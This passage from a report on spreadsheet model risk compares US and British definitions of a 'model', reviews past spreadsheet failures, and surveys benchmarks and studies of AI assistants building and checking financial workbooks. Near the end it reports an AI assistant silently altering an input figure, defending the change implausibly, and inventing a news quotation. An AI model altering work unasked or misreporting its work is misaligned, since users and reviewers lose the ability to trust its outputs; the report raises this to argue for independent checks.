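The spreadsheet of accruals was probably a tool under the 2011 guidance, because it only multiplies known figures and adds them up. The British definition, read alone, might include it, since multiplication is a mathematical technique. But the PRA says elsewhere in the statement that models produce estimates, forecasts, predictions or projections, and this spreadsheet produces none. It therefore needs testing and documented controls, but not validation. The 2026 guidance plainly excludes it.

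The loan valuation is harder to classify. It applies a financial theory by discounting future payments at the return that investors ask for, and the result is an estimate. That was enough to make it a model in 2011, and it still is in Britain. The 2026 guidance also requires a model to be complex, but the agencies did not define the word. The sheet has only five short formulas and a sum, so it looks like simple arithmetic. An examiner could argue that the agencies meant to exclude only arithmetic with no financial theory behind it. The exclusion in the guidance is ambiguous, because the phrase about theories may apply to the spreadsheets or only to the rule-based software mentioned after them.

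A VaR calculation is a model under all three definitions because it uses statistics to estimate a possible loss. But a bank could divide it into parts. JPMorgan's best-known error was in a formula that used only subtraction, addition and division to measure how much a rate had changed. If the bank had listed the sheet containing that formula separately from the VaR model, the sheet might have fallen outside the 2026 definition. A careful validator would still trace the model's inputs back to the sheet. In Britain the sheet would need testing even as a separate item.

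| | US, 2011 | Britain, since 2024 | US, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of accruals | Probably a tool | Not a model, but needs testing and documented controls | Not a model; the bank chooses the controls |
| Loan valuation | Model | Model | Unclear |
| VaR calculation | Model | Model | Model |

### Which past failures would have been covered

Suppose each definition had applied to every organization at the time, including those that were not banks. The results would have been roughly as follows:

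| Failure | US, 2011 | Britain, since 2024 | US, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allfirst's VaR check | Model | Model | Model |
| JPMorgan's VaR | Model | Model | Model |
| The West Coast rail loans | Model | Model | Model |
| Fannie Mae's mortgage commitments | Model if it estimated values | Model, or documented controls | Unclear |
| Allfirst's exchange rates | Not a model | Documented controls | Not a model |
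| TransAlta's bids | Not a model | Documented controls | Not a model |
| Kodak's severance costs | Probably not a model | Documented controls | Probably not a model |
| Standard Chartered's dollar position | Not a model | Documented controls | Not a model |
| Barclays' list of Lehman contracts | Not a model | Not a model | Not a model |

The narrower American definition makes little difference to this list, because most of the simple spreadsheets were not models under the 2011 definition either. Fannie Mae's spreadsheet may be the one exception. It applied an accounting rule that required current values, but it is unclear whether it estimated those values or only processed them. The list also contains only well-known failures, so it is poor evidence about ordinary valuation spreadsheets like the loan example.

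The British approach extends controls the furthest, to at least four spreadsheets that neither American definition treats as models. Those controls might have helped at TransAlta, where someone could have compared the bids with what the traders intended. But Kodak already had spreadsheet procedures, and staff did not follow them.

Meeting the definition of a model would not have been enough either. The 2011 guidance applied to JPMorgan's VaR model, but the bank's reviewers still approved the model. At Allfirst, the data contained false trades, so a validator would have had to ask where the data came from. None of these texts covered the West Coast model, but all of them would have given officials a reason to re-examine it. For example, the 2026 guidance recommends further analysis when a bank uses a model for a new purpose, and the transport officials were using theirs for a new purpose.

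### The case for narrowing, and the case against

The agencies attribute the changes to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. Sullivan & Cromwell adds that the 2011 definition "could be read to encompass a wide range of quantitative tools", which left banks unsure whether the guidance applied in full to simple tools. In 2025 the OCC had already told community banks that the guidance did not require them to validate their models every year.

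The strongest argument for a narrow definition is that it saves time. Brown and colleagues estimated a range in 2015 with a middle value of six weeks per model. At that rate, removing 50 simple spreadsheets from a bank's inventory would free 300 weeks of a team's time, or nearly six years. The bank could spend that time on models like JPMorgan's, where an error might cost far more.

Those 50 spreadsheets would still contain about 50 errors in total if each had 50 different formulas and 2% were wrong. Panko and Ordway objected to PwC's emphasis on complexity for a similar reason. Complexity is also a poor guide to the money at stake. In 2005, the FDIC's example of an overlooked model was a spreadsheet used to calculate the loan losses in a bank's accounts. In 2026, it signed guidance that could exclude such a spreadsheet if the calculation is simple enough.

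Banks can check spreadsheets without fully validating them. Powell's auditors took an average of 3.25 hours per spreadsheet, so they could have checked all 50 in about 163 hours, or roughly a month of one person's work. They would have missed some errors and could not have judged whether the assumptions were sound, but they would probably have found many of the wrong formulas. The British approach of testing simple calculations without fully validating them is therefore reasonable in principle. The extra staff that banks described to Oliver Wyman suggest that it takes more work in practice, though some of them were there to handle additional models and new procedures.

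A narrow definition also gives banks more reason to describe a calculation as simple. A bank that reclassifies a spreadsheet in Britain still has to document its controls, but in the United States it can decide what controls are appropriate, and an examiner may not learn that the spreadsheet exists. A Sullivan & Cromwell memo generally welcomes the flexibility but still advises banks to keep protections that match their risks.

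The PRA expects British banking groups within its scope to apply SS1/23 to their overseas subsidiaries. An American subsidiary of such a group would therefore have to treat the loan spreadsheet as a model, while an American competitor of the same size could classify it as simple arithmetic.

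## Spreadsheets written by AI

US supervisors left generative AI out of their April 2026 guidance, but staff at banks and companies can now ask it to build a whole financial model. The tools rely on large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text and can write formulas and code from a request in ordinary English. When a language model builds a spreadsheet, perhaps nobody has thought about how each formula should work, as a person building it by hand would have.

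### How the assistants work

Anthropic, an American AI company, opened a trial of Claude for Excel in October 2025 and released it to paying subscribers in January 2026 (Grossman and Hsu, *Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis*, 2026). OpenAI offers ChatGPT for Excel, and the Chinese developers of the Kimi and GLM models have similar products. Microsoft announced an agent mode for desktop Excel in 2025, according to *Back to the Future* (2026), a paper on testing such tools. An agent is an AI model that carries out a multi-step task without waiting for instructions between steps.

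The user opens a panel beside the spreadsheet, attaches any documents and types a request. An AI agent then reads cells, writes and runs short programs that fill in formulas, and rereads the changed cells to check them. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) tested eight AI models, allowing each up to 50 rounds of this work per task.

An assistant may build a sheet in a way a person would not. Grossman and Hsu found that Claude for Excel could not use Data Table, the Excel feature that recalculates a model for a range of inputs. Instead, it put the whole model into one formula and copied that down a column. In the loan example, this method would give a correct list of values for returns from 6% to 10%. But if a colleague later added a fee to the main calculation, the list would still show the old values.

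*MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to simulate more than 1,000 rows of trades. It calculated the results outside Excel and pasted in the numbers, which were correct but would not update when the inputs changed. In another file, a twelve-month figure added up the wrong quarters but still matched the expected answer because the quarterly figures were so close together.

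### How often the results are right

In 100 of the 321 tasks in *SpreadsheetBench 2*, the AI had to complete a financial model from which experts had removed parts. These workbooks had 15 worksheets on average, and each task required changes to about 1,165 cells. The best performer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, got 90% of those cells right on average, but only 34% of its workbooks were right in every cell. As with spreadsheets built by people, a modest error rate per cell leaves errors in most large files.

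In *MBABench-2.0*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) tested newer AI models in October 2026 on building workbooks from scratch. Finance experts wrote 101 tasks, ranging from personal finance to company valuations, and the longest would take an experienced modeller an estimated 33 hours. The study tested about 20 agents, which combined eight AI models with different ways of running them, such as a coding tool or an Excel add-in.

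A program compared each workbook's answers with the correct ones. Another AI model judged the workbooks on most of the 129 quality criteria, such as whether a reader can move the whole timeline by changing one date. Its verdicts matched human experts' 96% of the time in a sample of 12 workbooks.

| Test in 2026 | What counted as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| *SpreadsheetBench 2*, completing 100 financial models | Every cell correct | 34% |
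| *SpreadsheetBench 2*, repairing 100 workbooks with planted errors | Every cell correct | 12% |
| Poeltl and colleagues, tasks of medium difficulty or harder | Every answer correct | 59% |
| Poeltl and colleagues, hard tasks only | Every answer correct | 45% |
| Poeltl and colleagues, all 101 tasks | Every answer correct and few quality faults | 16% |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running in the company's coding tool, Codex, scored the 16%. That score understates how often the arithmetic was right. In one task, the agent had to forecast a company's daily accounts over ten years and answer 130 questions. Only Anthropic's Fable 5.1 answered all of them correctly, but its workbook still failed because the dates were fixed and it broke when key inputs changed a lot. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so current scores may be higher.

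Misread instructions caused 44% of the wrong answers, and a lack of professional judgment caused 28%. Among the stronger agents, these two causes accounted for 85% of wrong answers, because those agents rarely wrote a formula that didn't do what they intended.

One agent, for example, paid staff their full monthly salary twice a month. For a company that pays 50 people £4,000 a month, this would raise the monthly payroll from £200,000 to £400,000. Every formula in the column would follow the same pattern, so software that maps a sheet to find irregular formulas would show nothing unusual. Human reviewers also often miss mistakes that come from a wrong plan, and caught only 48% of them in Aurigemma and Panko's experiment.

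In *Experimenting with ChatGPT for Spreadsheet Formula Generation*, Thorne (2023) found that ChatGPT consistently wrote correct formulas when the request was complete. When details were missing, according to Thorne and Collins, it gave confident wrong answers. The models of 2026 can handle far larger tasks, but incomplete requests are still a common source of error.

### The same problem for people and AI

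The benchmark by Poeltl and colleagues has no human scores, so it cannot show whether AI makes more mistakes than people. Most working spreadsheets built by people contain errors too, and few people would get all 130 answers in the daily forecast right.

The closest match is the wall problem that Panko and Sprague gave to students in the 1990s. A contractor wants to bid on building a wall 20 feet long, 6 feet high and 2 feet thick, or 240 cubic feet. Two people work three eight-hour days at $10 an hour, plus 20% for benefits, so labour costs $576. Lava rock costs $3 a cubic foot, or $720 in total. Labour and rock together cost $1,296, and a 30% profit margin brings the bid to $1,684.80. The students also had to price a brick wall. Of those with little experience, 35% got the problem wrong, as did 24% of the small experienced group.

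In spring 2026, Grossman and Hsu gave Claude for Excel this problem and four others from business teaching. The two more capable versions of Claude built correct models for all five, usually within a few minutes. The smallest version sometimes made glaring errors, and Anthropic removed it from the product during the study.

A year earlier, Grossman, Chen and Datuashvili had got erratic results when they tried the wall problem on a ChatGPT add-on (*Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements*, 2026). One attempt produced a nearly perfect model, but another produced a file that Excel had to repair before opening, with some formulas wrong and others missing.

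Claude's result suggests that current assistants do better than beginners on small problems, but five problems are too few to estimate an error rate. An assistant that failed 24% of the time, like the experienced students, would still get all five right about once in four attempts. Claude may also have encountered the wall problem before, since teachers use it widely and the researchers and their students had entered it into AI tools dozens of times. But it solved another problem that the researchers believe no AI model had encountered.

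The largest of the five problems contained about 100 figures, and Claude altered one of them without being asked. The change affected only the sixth digit of the result. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that the new value made the calculation more stable, but Grossman, who has expertise in the method, did not believe it. In a separate exchange, Claude had supplied a quotation from a news site and admitted, when asked for the source, that it had made the quotation up. An assistant's account of its own work is therefore poor evidence that the work is right.

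### AI as a checker

AI models can also look for errors in spreadsheets that people have built. The 100 repair tasks in *SpreadsheetBench 2* used workbooks averaging 21 worksheets, and the instructions did not give the type or location of the errors. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected half of the affected cells on average but fully repaired only 12 workbooks.

Errors that Excel displays as codes such as #REF! were the hardest to repair, probably because the cause often lies on another worksheet. Claude corrected 18% of these cells, compared with 45% of the cells with mismatched units, the kind of mistake that AXA Rosenberg's programmers made.

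AI models have done better on small files. Thorne (2025), in *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, asked 20 models to find 12 errors planted in one spreadsheet. They found 8 on average (67%), but scores ranged from 2 to 12. In the experiments Panko collected, people found an average of 60% of errors, though in different spreadsheets. An untrained reviewer using one of the better AI models would probably catch more errors than either alone, if the two miss different ones.

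False alarms are a serious problem when AI checks financial statements. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) tested AI models on 105 sets of statements from large American companies, 43 of them clean and 62 with one planted error. In nine of 14 complete runs, the AI reported errors in 95% to 100% of the clean statements. A reviewer could hardly use such warnings to tell faulty statements from clean ones.

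Panda's instructions probably caused much of this. They listed sums for the AI to check, but published statements often show only the main items. Suppose a company lists cash of $40 million, unpaid customer bills of $30 million and stock of $20 million, and gives total current assets as $100 million. The missing $10 million may be in smaller items the statement leaves out. An AI model that treats the list as complete will report an error.

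In one run, the AI caught every planted error and flagged none of the clean statements. When Panda rounded the altered figures, as is normal in real accounts, the AI caught 79% of the errors. An ordinary program with 15 fixed rules also flagged no clean statements, but it missed nearly half of the errors in the full collection. With 30 rules, the program caught every error but also flagged every clean statement.

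*Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI models rarely flagged correct statements as faulty, but struggled to locate and correct real errors. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), which used written financial documents, most models found fewer than half of the errors. A finance department would have to measure both misses and false alarms on its own files before relying on such a checker.

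### Whether people check AI's work

*TableTalk* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), a study of a spreadsheet agent, found that participants barely tested the formulas they received. Evaluators later found errors in the results, and the paper concluded that participants had relied on the AI too much. But people barely test their own spreadsheets either, and the study did not give anyone a colleague's spreadsheet to review, so it cannot show that AI makes people less careful.

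Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, tried to involve users earlier with an agent that paused after each important step to show and explain the formula. Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, used this version for one task and an ordinary agent for another. With the pauses, they noticed slightly more problems (2.12 per session against 1.75) but completed about the same share of the work (53% against 50%).

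Participants could explain much better what the step-by-step agent had done, which would help anyone responsible for the file. However, one said they trusted it more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". With only 16 participants, the study is too small to show whether the pauses reduce errors.

### Reports of errors reaching outsiders

Several surveys in 2026 suggested that AI errors were already getting past finance staff. In Macabacus' *62% of financial services professionals* (2026), 62% of respondents said an AI-generated error had reached a client. In O'Bannon's *1 in 4 Execs Admit Financial Reporting AI Errors* (2026), a quarter of executives admitted to AI errors in financial reporting. Datarails' *Finance Teams Now Spend a Quarter of Their Week Fact-Checking AI* (2026) reported that finance teams spend 26% of their working time verifying or correcting AI output.

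Macabacus and Datarails sell software to finance departments, so they gain from alarming figures. The 62% is also a share of people, not of files, so if 20 colleagues heard about one bad presentation that reached a client, all 20 could answer yes. Datarails announced that every chief financial officer now uses AI as standard, which suggests an unusual sample or a very loose question.

The figure of one in four is close to the result of the 2011 survey by Coster and colleagues, in which 21% of respondents said internal reviews had found such errors caused by spreadsheets. Their question was different, but the similarity is a reason not to assume that AI has made matters worse.

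There is no well-documented case of an AI-written formula that misstated a company's published accounts. Thorne and Collins, whose collection of failures runs to 2026, treat AI-written spreadsheets as a future risk. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that none have occurred, because companies' disclosures are often vague, and a company that finds a wrong formula may not know whether a person or an AI assistant wrote it.

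### What regulators ask for

The PCAOB's standard on internal control makes no exception for AI. If the loan sheet feeds a listed bank's accounts, the bank needs the same controls over an AI-written version as over one written by a person.

The 2026 guidance for American banks excludes generative AI, and so excludes an AI assistant that writes spreadsheets. A complex workbook that values loans or estimates losses can still be a model if an assistant wrote it, and the bank should then validate the workbook. The guidance gives no advice on whether the bank should also test the assistant.

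In June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors in Britain, published guidance on the use of AI in audits, including what auditors should document. It also reported that the six largest audit firms were not formally monitoring how automated tools affected the quality of their work. The guidance covers auditors' own tools, not how a company should control a spreadsheet that an AI assistant built for its finance staff.

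### Which older controls still work

AI-written spreadsheets weaken cell-by-cell inspection more than any other control. At 100 formulas an hour, a reviewer needs two hours for a workbook with 200 different formulas. An analyst who asks an assistant for five such workbooks a day creates ten hours of daily review. Long formulas take more time to check, and Poeltl and colleagues found that agents often wrote deeply nested ones on harder tasks.

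Checks inside the workbook are no substitute if the same assistant wrote them. Poeltl and colleagues quote this formula, which was meant to summarize a list of checks:

`=IF(COUNTIF(D7:D30,"FAIL")=0,"OK","FAIL")`

Dozens of workbooks from several AI agents had a summary of their checks that could show OK even when a check was broken. The summary counted the cells that contained the word FAIL and showed OK if there were none, but a broken check shows an error code such as #VALUE! instead of FAIL.

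The OCC's old method of building a model twice also works less well if AI builds both versions. In the daily forecast, seven agents made the same mistake when asked how much cash had moved. They reported a balance of 933.6 million instead of the movement of 26.4 million. A second agent could easily have confirmed the first one's mistake. A person who builds the second version from the original request is more likely to read it differently, but this takes up much of the time AI saved.

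Changing the inputs is still a quick and effective way to check a spreadsheet. If an assistant has pasted in numbers instead of formulas, they will not change when the loan's interest rate does. Setting the required return to 0% exposes faulty formulas in an AI-written loan sheet too. Comparing every input with the source document would catch an altered figure like the one in Grossman and Hsu's study, and ordinary software can do this without reading any formulas.

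An AI assistant can produce a new workbook for each question, so an inventory of every file would soon become unmanageable. A company could instead register a spreadsheet when someone first uses its result in the accounts, a payment or a decision. Thorne and Collins similarly recommend matching the amount of review to the importance of the decision, whatever the size of the file.

A named owner is still useful, but only if they understand the calculation. Thorne and Collins describe the 2026 Hobart Cup, an Australian horse race that was about 37 metres too short. Experienced staff had known to make an informal correction to the spreadsheet of starting positions, but they left without passing this on. The owner of an AI-written spreadsheet may lack such knowledge from the start. Before signing, the owner should at least be able to explain the method and its assumptions without asking the assistant.
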